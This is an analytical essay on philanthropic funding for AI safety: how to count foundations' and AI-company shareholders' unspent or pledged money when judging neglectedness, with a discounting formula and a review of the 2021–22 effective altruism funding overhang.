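# Unspent philanthropic money and the neglectedness of AI safety

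## Neglectedness, and the kinds of money not yet spent

Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources already go to a problem. Donors use it to help judge how much good an extra dollar or worker would do, reasoning that the first people to work on a problem take the easiest gains. The idea is part of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to put their money and working time where they will do the most good.

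Philanthropists spend less than $2bn a year on AI safety, meaning work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. But foundations and the owners of AI-company shares hold hundreds of billions of dollars that may one day go to charity, and some of that may go to AI safety. To judge whether the field is neglected, a donor has to decide how much of this unspent money to count.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The best-known version today is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a charity that gives careers advice. It uses the names scale and solvability for importance and tractability, and defines each factor as a ratio:

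- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars (or extra people)

Multiplying the ratios for scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The neglectedness ratio depends on how much a field already spends. An extra million dollars raises the resources of a field that spends $100m a year by 1%, but raises those of a field that spends $1bn by only 0.1%. If the two problems are alike in scale and solvability, the money does ten times as much good in the smaller field.

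Diminishing returns justify the arithmetic. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, an extremely effective way to improve health that governments and large foundations already fund on a huge scale. Because they have funded the cheapest and easiest work, a new donor's money goes to what is left, such as vaccinating children who are hard to reach. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources buys roughly the same amount of progress.

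80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons. They may instead have looked at the problem and correctly concluded that nothing works. The essay *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that the movement gives neglectedness too much weight, with very little justification.

80,000 Hours' definition also counts only the people and dollars working on a problem now, although the organization acknowledges that some problems will receive much more effort in future than others. It suggests considering where resources are heading, but offers no general method for accounting for future effort. This omission does little harm when a cause has a steady budget, but AI safety's budget is changing.

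### What donors spend now, and what may be coming

The fullest public tally of giving is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors finance charitable projects. The rows of its funder-by-funder table add up to about $566m for 2025 and about $1.85bn for 2026, though the 2026 figure is partly a forecast.

More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The next largest funder in 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba would run the foundation's work on "AI resilience", which covers the new problems that more capable AI brings. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money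 through recommendations to them. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, each plan to give up to about $100m this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz.

The 2026 total is somewhat doubtful. It includes $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, which said in June that it was finalising more than $130m of AI resilience grants but had not published a list of them by November. It also includes $200m from Longview, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Without these two amounts, the total is about $1.4bn. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient gives to organisations that make grants of their own. Some rows also seem to include money for other causes. Manifund enters $35m for the Survival and Flourishing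 Fund in 2025, while *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns only 86% of that year's giving to AI.

A subtler problem is that funders report commitments, which can pay for several years of work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168m for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, $351m in 2025 and a projected total of over $1bn in 2026, including $352m in August alone. But the 2026 grants include more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and Coefficient has also recommended $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Some of the money counted as 2026 spending will therefore sit in the recipients' bank accounts until 2027 or later.

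The figures also don't show how much goes to technical research and how much to policy work. Manifund does not divide its totals that way, and Coefficient uses categories such as fieldbuilding, which can serve both.

Other estimates define AI safety spending differently. In *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026), Pierre Chuzeville models scenarios for future funding. He counts only what he calls strict AI safety and starts from $0.22bn for 2025, well under half of Manifund's figure for that year. In the other direction, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives about $1bn a year for AI alignment and control, along with about 1,000 researchers. The same guide puts philanthropic spending at about $400m a year on factory farming, $1bn on pandemic prevention and $6–10bn on climate change. So if Manifund's 2026 forecast is even roughly right, AI safety now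 receives more philanthropic money than factory farming or pandemic prevention, two causes that effective altruists usually describe as neglected, but much less than climate change.

The Manifund totals leave out government spending and what AI companies spend on making their own products safe. Both are excluded here because the question is whether donors should treat other donors' unspent funds as already in the field. A full measure of neglectedness would have to include company safety research, since much of it addresses the same technical problems as donor-funded work.

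In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe wrote of a "third wave of American philanthropy" that would create some $370bn of new philanthropic assets, mainly from the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Next Web explains that this figure combines the holdings of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. If these holders gave away about 10% a year, they would give close to $40bn annually. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the assets at perhaps $400bn and finds the 10% rate not unreasonable, but warns that everything depends on the share prices of two potentially volatile companies.

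The $370bn is two hundred times AI safety's present budget of $1.85bn a year, but this ratio doesn't predict the field's growth. The $370bn is a stock of assets rather than a yearly flow, and its holders can give to anything from malaria nets to universities. Chuzeville tries to correct for both problems by adjusting for how much of the wealth holders can turn into cash, how fast they give and which causes they choose. In his base case, $6.84bn a year is available to strict AI safety from 2028. He states that this is a scenario, not a forecast or committed capital.

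On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, yearly spending of $1bn earns a neglectedness score of 4, and each tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by two points. Manifund's 2025 total scores about 4.5 and its 2026 total about 3.5, a drop of a full point in one year without any of the new fortunes. Chuzeville's $6.84bn would score about 2.3. That would reduce what neglectedness contributes to the value of a dollar by a further factor of nearly four from Manifund's 2026 total, or by a factor of 31 from Chuzeville's own narrow baseline for 2025. Either reduction would change how AI safety ranks against other causes, if the money is real.

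### How firmly the money is committed

Unspent capital is money or shares that people hold, pledge or expect to give, but that have not yet paid for any work. How firmly it is committed depends on who can still change their mind. The legal column below covers the United States, where most of the large funders are.

| Kind of money | Who can still change the decision | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
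| Cash in a foundation | The board, which chooses the causes and the timing; the donor cannot take the money back | A private foundation must distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, to any charitable purpose |
| Money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants | The donor in practice; the charity that runs the account has the final say | The money must go to charity, with no deadline |
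| A binding pledge | The donor and the recipient by agreement, or the donor alone if a condition fails | The recipient may be able to sue, depending on the state, the wording and whether it relied on the promise |
| A public but revocable pledge | The donor, at any time | Nothing |
| A gift that others merely expect | The owner of the money, who has promised nothing | Nothing |

The table ranks money by how sure it is to reach charity, and the order can differ for how sure it is to reach AI safety. A private foundation with $10bn has to pay out roughly $500m a year, but it can meet that duty entirely with grants for malaria nets. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes at Coefficient. A binding pledge to a named AI safety laboratory ranks below foundation cash in the table but is a much better guide to that laboratory's budget. The 5% rule also applies only to private foundations, and public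 charities have no minimum payout.

Legal payout requirements are also a poor guide to how fast funds pay out. Donor-advised funds have no deadline, but Bridgespan (2024) cites a national study in which their median payout was 9% a year. Among private foundations that answered a separate survey, only 11% paid out more than 9% of their assets in 2023. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but they make it hard to argue that money in a donor-advised fund is idle merely because it has no legal deadline. They also give context for Ransohoff's assumed 10% payout, which is twice the legal minimum for a private foundation. At that minimum, $370bn would yield $18.5bn a year instead of nearly $40bn.

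Even a foundation that wants to give may do so slowly because it has too few grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient, wrote in May that each time the organisation fails to hire a grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) is a recruitment notice, so he had reason to stress the problem.

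Pledges are harder to classify because the public rarely sees the paperwork, and many carry conditions. When Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors make grants together, announced its first round in July 2026, Tallinn's $10m depended on other funders putting in $10m, and part of Moskovitz's money depended on the first round going well. Donors can also fail to follow through on an announcement without formally breaking a promise. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20m a year to AI safety. The money seems not to have materialised, and the fund's website no longer carries the statement. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation days after publishing it because of the recipient's public statements, and its funders declined to pay the rest of the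 grant.

The best-known promises in this area are revocable. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others, have taken the Giving What We Can Pledge, by which people promise at least a tenth of their income to charities they consider effective, and all seven of the company's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the Giving What We Can Pledge is not legally binding. Moral pressure and concern for reputation still give people some reason to keep their pledges, and two outside observers interviewed by Transformer expect Anthropic's people mostly to do so. One of them, David Callahan of the trade publication *Inside Philanthropy*, also says that very rich people tend to give little or nothing in the early years, partly because they are busy. Even pledges that are kept may therefore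 add nothing to the field's budget in the next few years.

Money that people only expect is the least certain kind, and attaching a number to it can make it seem more certain than it is. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance over the next several years. The amount they hope to deploy includes investments in companies as well as grants.

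Ransohoff's $370bn combines several of these kinds of money. The OpenAI Foundation's stake already belongs to a charity, but it is held in shares whose price can fall. The Anthropic founders' part is a revocable pledge, and much of the employees' part is money they are only expected to give. In Chuzeville's model the foundation accounts for $221.5bn, about 70% of his total, so most of the estimated wealth is legally committed to charity, but very little of it is committed to AI safety. The estimates differ most on the employees' part, which Chuzeville puts at $10.9bn, while the figure he takes from Ransohoff is $60bn.

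## When future money lowers the value of a dollar today

Even a donor who knew exactly how much of the new AI wealth would go to charity would have to decide how much of it to set against a gift made this year. There are three plausible rules:

- Current spending: count only what the field spends now.
- Committed capital: count all the money that its owners have committed to the field, spent or not.
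- Expected use: count only the money likely to pay for work in the field while that work can still matter.

### The case for each rule

Current spending is the usual measure of neglectedness, both in the EA Forum's entry *Neglectedness* and at 80,000 Hours. Donors can observe it, and those who rely on it won't withhold donations because of a fortune that later disappears.

The rule also has a theoretical defence. Cotton-Barratt, who quantified the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, modelled a problem whose funding grows by a constant percentage each year. He found that the value of an extra dollar is then roughly inversely proportional to the current year's spending. If growth is steady, a donor can infer the size of later budgets from this year's. AI safety fits this model badly. By Manifund's count, its funding will more than triple between 2025 and 2026, and a few stock-market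 listings could add a large sum at once.

The best argument for counting committed capital is that funders react to one another. Suppose a foundation has set aside $10bn for a field and intends to fund every good project. If an outside donor gives $1m to one of those projects, the foundation gives $1m less, and the project's budget stays the same. This is one form of what Budolfson and Spears call the "hidden zero problem". They write the good done per dollar donated as a product of three factors: the good done per unit of a charity's activity, the activity per dollar of its budget, and the change in its budget per dollar donated. If the change in budget is zero, the gift does no good, however excellent the charity is. A donor could not detect this from the foundation's yearly grants, because the gift replaces money the foundation has not yet spent.

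Both of these rules can give badly wrong answers. The current-spending rule gives no weight to a $10bn fund that will pay out next year, while the committed-capital rule gives full weight to one that will pay out over fifty years. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that the value of extra work on a problem depends on the total resources that people will devote to it before they need the solution. The expected-use rule is based on this argument, so it counts unspent money only if the money will buy work in time.

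### From logarithmic returns to a formula

The expected-use rule needs an assumption about how fast returns diminish. The usual assumption, which 80,000 Hours shares, is that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt derives this from how widely problems within a field vary in cost. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost about $1m each to solve, ten that cost $10m and ten that cost $100m, with the expensive ones no more valuable on average than the cheap ones. Solving the first ten costs $10m, the next ten $100m and the last ten $1bn. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before and does about as much good.

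This holds even if researchers don't choose their problems perfectly. Cotton-Barratt gets roughly logarithmic returns whether researchers start with the best-value problems or the easiest ones. If they work on everything at once, returns diminish somewhat more slowly.

Some evidence supports the pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, as we would expect if returns are logarithmic. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same relationship for first-rate scientific discoveries. But drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons too, and Cotton-Barratt calls the pattern a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation.

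In symbols, if R is the total that a field spends, then

Progress = k × ln(R) + c

where k and c are constants. The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve, k/R, so doubling R halves the value of a dollar. To apply this to unspent money, a donor can estimate R as

R = F + Σ (A × p × s × w)

The symbol Σ means that the donor adds up the bracket for every block of new capital. The terms are:

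- F, what the field would spend within the window without the new capital. The window is the period in which work can still affect the outcome.
- A, the value of one block of capital, such as one founder's pledge.
- p, the chance that the owner gives it away.
- s, the share that goes to the field if the owner does give.
- w, the fraction of that share that funders and organisations turn into work within the window.

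If F already includes a foundation's expected grants, adding the foundation's assets as a block of capital counts the same money twice. F and s also have to use the same definition of the field. Taking F from a narrow count of AI safety, such as Chuzeville's, and s from a broad one will make the new money look larger than it is.

In an example with invented numbers, a field expects to spend $2bn over five years, and a company founder then pledges $20bn to charity. The chance that the founder gives the money is 0.6, the field's share is 0.25, and organisations can turn half of that share into work within the five years. The pledge therefore adds an expected $20bn × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = $1.5bn to the field's spending.

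| What the donor counts | R | Fall in the value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $2bn | None |
| Committed capital (the whole pledge) | $22bn | 91% |
| Expected use | $3.5bn | 43% |

On 80,000 Hours' scale, a tenfold increase in spending lowers a problem's neglectedness score by two points. The pledge therefore lowers the field's score by about half a point under the expected-use rule and just over two points under the committed-capital rule. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their total scores differ by four points or more, and it treats a gap of three or less as a close call. The choice of rule could therefore turn a clear lead into a close call, but it would rarely determine a ranking by itself.

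The 43% is too high even on the example's own assumptions, which imply a fall of 33%. R will be $4.5bn if the founder gives, which has a probability of 60%, and $2bn otherwise. As Cotton-Barratt notes, the right quantity is the average of 1/R across such cases, not one over the average R.

The difference is larger when the outcome is closer to all or nothing. Suppose the founder will choose a single cause, with a one-in-four chance of choosing this field. The field then has a 15% chance of an extra $10bn of useful work and an 85% chance of nothing. The expected addition is still $1.5bn, but the value of a dollar today falls by only about 13%, because a dollar is worth most if the $10bn never arrives. For the same reason, a donor should not treat several pledges as independent if they all depend on the shares of one company, since they are likely to shrink together.

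Cotton-Barratt's total also includes work already done, which the formula leaves out. If the invented field had spent $2bn before the window opened, R would rise from $4bn to $5.5bn, and the value of a dollar would fall by 27%. The correction is smaller for AI safety because the field spent little in the past compared with now.

### Work that cannot wait

The formula pools all spending within a window, as if money in the fifth year could buy anything that money in the first year could. But some work has to come first. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* responds to the philosopher William MacAskill's advice that large donors should mostly invest now and give later. It argues that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. Funders also need time to learn from their results and to practise giving on a large scale. A bigger budget later can't make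 up for much of that lost time.

Suppose the invented field spends $0.8bn of its $2bn in the first two years, and the extra $1.5bn all arrives afterwards. The pledge then has no effect on the value of a dollar for work that can only be done in those two years. For work that can only be done in the last three years, it raises spending from $1.2bn to $2.7bn and cuts the value of a dollar by 56%. The 43% figure applies only to work that people could do equally well at any time.

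*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* applies this reasoning to a $100,000 gift that would add 9% to funding this year but only 1% next year. Its author, a donor, wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began funding it, and concludes that he should probably give more now. Whether other donors should do the same also depends on investment returns, which models of when to spend take into account.

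Early spending can also make later money more useful. In the invented example, half of the money that reaches the field is not turned into useful work in time. If $10m spent now on recruiting grantmakers and starting organisations raised w from 0.50 to 0.51, it would turn another $30m of the pledge into useful work. So a large pledge can lower the value of an ordinary research grant while raising the value of preparing the field to spend the pledge. Ransohoff, the source of the $370bn estimate, argues that without enough projects that appeal to the new donors, "the dollars won't get spent". *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* disputes that claim but agrees that many more people will be needed to allocate the money and build projects.

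Cotton-Barratt also models an extreme case of early work leading to later work, in which adding 1% to the work done so far on a problem leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total, so the value of extra work depends only on how much people have done already. Future money then doesn't lower the value of a dollar today. He says these assumptions are probably unrealistic, and that he designed this model and his basic one to err in opposite directions. The basic model seems more accurate for a founder's pledge, because most of the money depends on the company's share price and the founder's intentions, which a safety grant made this year will hardly affect.

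### Projects that other funders would refuse, or would pay for anyway

The share s describes a whole field, but a donor gives to a particular project. New donors may dislike some kinds of work and never fund them. Suppose the invented field consists of two halves that will spend $1bn each, and all $1.5bn from the pledge goes to one of them. The value of a dollar then falls by 60% in that half and stays the same in the other.

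Such refusals are hard to predict from a funder's stated cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives most of its money to AI work, but it withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements. A donor considering an organisation that other funders avoid should therefore use a much lower s than the field's average, perhaps zero.

If another funder would pay for the project anyway, a gift to it frees the funder's money for something else, which still has some value. Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the freed money by a factor, such as 0.8 if the funder's other projects are useful but a little worse than the ones the donor could have found. The factor need not be zero, but it could be close to zero if the funder will hold the money until after the window has closed. Some donors therefore measure what the freed money buys by the funder's bar instead, which is the lowest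 value per dollar at which it will still make a grant.

In his main calculation, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the donor's gift does not affect other people's funding. He thinks this is about right in the very short term. Over longer periods, a gift could attract other funders by showing that a field is worthwhile, or drive them away by using up the best opportunities. He had no data on which effect is larger.

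### If returns are not logarithmic

The assumption of logarithmic returns is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field's life. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in scientific fields with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and followed a square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt says that counting contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress, but the square-root result may fit AI safety better because the field is young. With square-root returns, the value of a dollar is proportional to 1/√R, and the 43% fall becomes 24%. The fall is larger if returns diminish faster than logarithmically, for instance because the field has only a few good ideas to fund. It would be 67% if the value of a dollar were proportional to 1/R².

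Returns can also come in lumps, with little benefit until funding reaches a threshold. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that the movement's methods for assessing charities rest on an empirical assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. Smooth returns are a poor model for a testing centre that costs $100m to open and is useless with only $20m. If a future donor is likely to supply the other $80m, the first $20m is worth more because of that donor, whereas the formula would treat it as worth less.

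### How long the window lasts

Both F and w depend on when dangerous AI arrives, which nobody knows. If it arrives soon, the field will have spent little by then and most of the new fortunes will have come too late. In his 2015 paper on this problem, Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at its arrival in the following fifty years. He collected estimates from a handful of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

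Their median estimates made early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But work done at the time would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these three numbers gives work on the early case about three times the value of work on the late case. The estimates were informal, and those for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. His alternative model, in which early work leads to later work, favoured the late case by about half. He concluded only that the two kinds of work were of similar value, with weak evidence for giving more attention to the early case.

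The same reasoning greatly reduces the effect of a pledge. Suppose the invented field spends $0.4bn a year and its window is equally likely to last two years or ten. In two years it spends $0.8bn, and none of the pledge arrives in time. In ten years it spends $4bn, and w rises to 0.9, so the pledge adds an expected $2.7bn. Averaging 1/R over the two windows, the pledge lowers the value of a dollar today by only 7%, because most of that value comes from the two-year case, which the pledge doesn't affect. This assumes that a dollar can pay for useful work within two years, which is more plausible if it goes to an existing research team than to a doctoral scholarship.

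Most of these corrections make the simple formula's 43% look too high for money spent on urgent work now. But the figure may be too low for work that could wait, and for projects the new donors are especially keen to fund.

### Estimating the value of a dollar directly

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) points out that people sometimes use "neglectedness" to mean something other than how few resources a cause has now. Some mean how much more the donor cares about the cause than the rest of society. Others mean that more resources would lead to more promising projects, which is close to asking what an extra dollar would achieve.

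Some critics of the framework think donors should ask only what an extra dollar would achieve. Total spending is a proxy for that, but a donor who can estimate a grant's value directly doesn't need it. If a charity knows what it costs to save a life with malaria nets, its donors can judge the value of another net without knowing how much the world spends on malaria. They also don't have to assume that returns diminish in any particular way. To fill in 80,000 Hours' three ratios accurately, a donor would already have to know roughly what an extra dollar achieves.

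80,000 Hours replies that direct estimates are extremely hard in many cases. It gives three examples: political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing; original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take; and fields whose methods nobody has studied well. AI safety has all three difficulties.

Future money also complicates a direct estimate, because the estimate depends on what would happen without the gift. Cotton-Barratt gives a rough estimate for nuclear fusion research. He assumes the world spends $5bn a year on it, success would be worth $1,000bn a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level. An extra dollar then produces about $22 of benefit. If spending were $10bn a year, the same calculation would give about $11.

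The critics are right about individual grants when donors can get the facts. A donor who can see a laboratory's accounts should ask what it would do with another $1m and who else would pay for it. Counting the field's expected money is useful when nobody can answer those questions well, such as when a donor is choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention.

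## The funding overhang of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 and 2022, donors in the effective altruism movement seemed to hold about a hundred times what they gave away in a year. Members called this a "funding overhang", meaning that the movement had a lot of money relative to the people and projects ready to use it. They argued over whether further donations were still worth much, and whether people should stop trying to earn money for the movement.

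Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had written about an overhang since 2015, and he helped to spread the term in July 2021 with *Is effective altruism growing?*, published by 80,000 Hours. The article estimated that about $46bn was committed to effective altruism, that this sum had grown by 37% a year since 2015, and that donors gave about $420m a year, or roughly 1% of it. Todd made most of these estimates off the top of his head, and 80,000 Hours warned on the EA Forum that he had not checked the figures with the donors.

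### Where the $46bn came from

| Donors | Todd's figure | How he reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | $22.5bn | 90% of Forbes's $25bn estimate of Moskovitz's wealth |
| The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | $16.5bn | Mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth after a July 2021 funding round |
| GiveWell's other donors | $3.3bn | The present value of $100m a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2bn | A guess, possibly much too low |
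| Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs | $0.8bn | 25% of $3.1bn pledged |
| Giving What We Can | $0.5bn | $2.3bn pledged, assuming 80% drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | $0.5bn | A guess |
| Total | $46.1bn | Could easily be off by $10bn |

The top two rows make up 85% of the total, and Todd discounted them far less than the pledges in the lower rows. He expected Founders Pledge members to give a quarter of what they had promised. But he entered $16.5bn for FTX when Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's whole fortune at $16.2bn, reasoning that Bankman-Fried intended to donate most of it and other founders planned to give too. They had so far given only millions a year and had no foundation. If Todd had counted only a quarter of the FTX money, that row would have been about $4bn and the total about $34bn.

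80,000 Hours warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and that its founders would crash the price if they tried to sell a large part of their shares, but Todd deducted nothing for either risk. The FTX money disappeared when the company collapsed in November 2022.

The Moskovitz row is also less certain than it looks. Measure is unceasing (2022) quotes a message from Moskovitz that November saying that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was about right, except that it left out some $3bn of foundation assets. Todd had used Forbes's figure, which Moskovitz said was about half of Bloomberg's.

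Some of the arithmetic is also imprecise. Todd said he valued the GiveWell donations at a 4% discount rate, but at that rate a constant $100m a year is worth $2.5bn. The $3.3bn figure requires either a 3% rate or, still at 4%, donations that grow by 1% a year. The 37% growth rate was calculated by comparing $46bn with a guess of $10bn for 2015 and spreading the increase over five years. Over the six years to 2021, the rate is 29% a year, or about 20% without FTX.

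The 1% payout rate comes from dividing $420m of annual giving by $46bn of capital, but the two figures have different dates. The $420m was an estimate from early 2020, based partly on Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) average grants in 2017–2019. The $46bn included gains from the later boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Much of the apparently hoarded money was therefore new wealth that donors had not had time to give away. Still, $420m was low by the movement's own standards. The median view at a 2020 meeting of its leaders was that donors should give 3% of their capital each year, which would have been $1.4bn on capital of $46bn.

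A year later, Ugarte applied Todd's method to updated inputs in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* and estimated a total of $43bn, with Moskovitz's wealth sharply down and the FTX money up. He expected giving of about $600m a year, or 1.4% of that total.

### Comparing the money with the people

A large stock of money is an overhang only in relation to something else, and Todd compared it with the number of people committed to the movement, who were harder to count. 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk Todd gave in October 2021, explains his method. About 900 people had described themselves as highly engaged in a 2019 survey of the movement. Todd estimated a response rate of 40% by checking how many members of a known group, such as the staff of one organisation, had filled in the survey. That gave about 2,300 highly engaged people. With a looser definition and a year's growth,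 he reached 7,400 active members in 2020. His estimates of the growth rate ranged from zero to 30% a year.

80,000 Hours' July article illustrated the overhang with figures it called "semi-made-up". The example assumes that donors want to employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each, and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10bn | $50bn |
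| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Sustainable spending per year | $200m | $1,000m |
| Cost of employing 30% of members | $75m | $225m |
| Overhang per year | $125m | $775m |

The overhang here is a yearly surplus, not the whole stock of money. It is very sensitive to the inputs. Without the $16.5bn from FTX, the 2021 surplus falls to $445m. If donors instead planned to use up their capital over thirty years, Todd thought they could spend 3–4% a year, which would raise their budget by 50–100%. The calculation also leaves out non-members, although donors can hire them or fund academic research. Todd claimed that a shortage of members would make donors miss some especially good opportunities, not that they would have nothing to fund.

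He also estimated the dollar value of the members' work. If a member's work is worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and the average career has twenty years left, 7,400 members are worth between $7.4bn and $74bn. His central figure was $20bn, well below the $46bn in funding. In the economy as a whole, by contrast, economists usually find that human capital is worth more than physical capital. But the top of his range is well above $46bn, so this comparison is weak evidence for an overhang.

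### How little of the money was for AI safety

None of the rows in Todd's table was earmarked for AI safety. His companion estimate, 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), divides $416m of giving in 2019 by cause. Global health received $185m, farm animal welfare $55m, biosecurity $41m and AI risk $40m. The AI risk funding was 10% of that year's giving and equal to less than 0.1% of the $46bn stock.

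Even the $40m may overstate normal spending, because Todd averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017–2019, and a large grant to OpenAI inflated the 2017 total. In the July article he explained that funding for AI safety was spent slowly because the field had to build a professional community, while biosecurity already had one that donors could fund.

The field had a larger share of the movement's people than of its money. About 18% of the most engaged members, or roughly 430 people, worked on AI. 80,000 Hours valued their labour at $100,000 a year each and estimated that AI received 13% of the movement's combined money and labour. Participants at a 2020 meeting thought it should get 28%, but many of them came from organisations focused on the long-term future, whose staff were likely to favour AI.

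The money available to a field depends heavily on the share of a general fund that donors assign to it. If AI safety had eventually received 10% of the $46bn, it would have had $4.6bn, which would fund $92m a year at Todd's 2% rate. At 28%, it would have had $12.9bn, or $258m a year. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the $40m that donors actually spent corresponds to a neglectedness score of about 6.8, and $258m a year would correspond to 5.2.

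### What people concluded from it

Todd's main advice was about careers. He thought that earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, had become less valuable relative to working on the problems directly. The movement had encouraged some people to earn to give since about 2011. The scarcest people were those who could put money to use: researchers with ideas for large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. 80,000 Hours reported that Todd would typically prefer one more good person in such a role to $3m a year in donations, and often to $10m a year.

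Jobs were still hard to get, even though the field had too few skilled people for its money. Todd counted about 40 junior and supporting vacancies in two months, or 240 a year, and estimated that perhaps 1,000 early-career members wanted one. Organisations needed more leaders before they could create more of these jobs.

In the October talk, Todd said that to raise giving from $400m a year to more than $1bn, the movement would have to grow enormously or start projects that could absorb much more money. Members had begun to use the term "megaprojects" for projects that could use $100m a year well. Many existing projects would struggle to use more than $10m. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that Todd didn't know what the megaprojects should be. Donors could immediately spend billions on cash transfers to poor people or on clean-energy research, but Todd thought they were right to wait for projects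 that might do ten times as much good per dollar.

MacAskill (2022) wrote *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* in May 2022, when Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth had reached $24bn. He used "potential funding" to mean the assets of people who plan to give to effective altruism's causes. Spending only the investment return on these assets, at 5% a year after inflation, would mean giving about $2bn annually.

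Fortune (2022) reported that FTX's foundation, the Future Fund, had planned to give at least $100m in its first year, and possibly $1bn. MacAskill assumed it would give $300m, a very fast start for a new funder. But the return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang would have been about $1.5bn, so $1.2bn of the return would have gone unspent, along with all of the capital.

MacAskill concluded that the movement should care less about frugality and more about projects that could grow, even if each dollar did somewhat less good. He also wanted funders to investigate small grants less and try more things. In his example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 achieve nothing. The other leads to a project that can absorb $100m and does 20% more good per dollar than the funder's weakest grants. The experiment costs $10m and produces an improvement worth $20m. It is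 worthwhile only because the funder has so much left to spend. If the successful project could absorb less than $50m, the improvement would be worth less than the experiment cost.

Funders lowered their standards of evidence and, to some extent, their standards of value. GiveWell was considering charities five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, down from its previous threshold of eight times. But the Future Fund still rejected over 95% of the applications to a recent open call.

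MacAskill's case for spending on recruitment is less convincing. He calculated that a $200 place at an introductory retreat would pay for itself if it had more than a one-in-500,000 chance of producing someone who later gave $100m. This treats a future dollar as equal to a present one, but the movement was spending so freely because money had become abundant, and another large donor would have added more of it. The chance of recruiting a good manager might have been a better reason to fund the retreat.

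He worried that visible extravagance could put off people with strong moral motives, that members could start believing whatever attracted grants, and that mediocre projects could survive when they should close. He also warned that total funding could fall a lot, especially if FTX crashed. Even so, he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little with the money than by spending it badly.

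### Whether small gifts still mattered

Some people drew the stronger conclusion that small donors could no longer do much good because large funders would pay for every good project. The usual reply was that even if a small donor's gift led a large funder to give less to the same project, the funder could spend the difference on the next project on its list, which was probably nearly as good.

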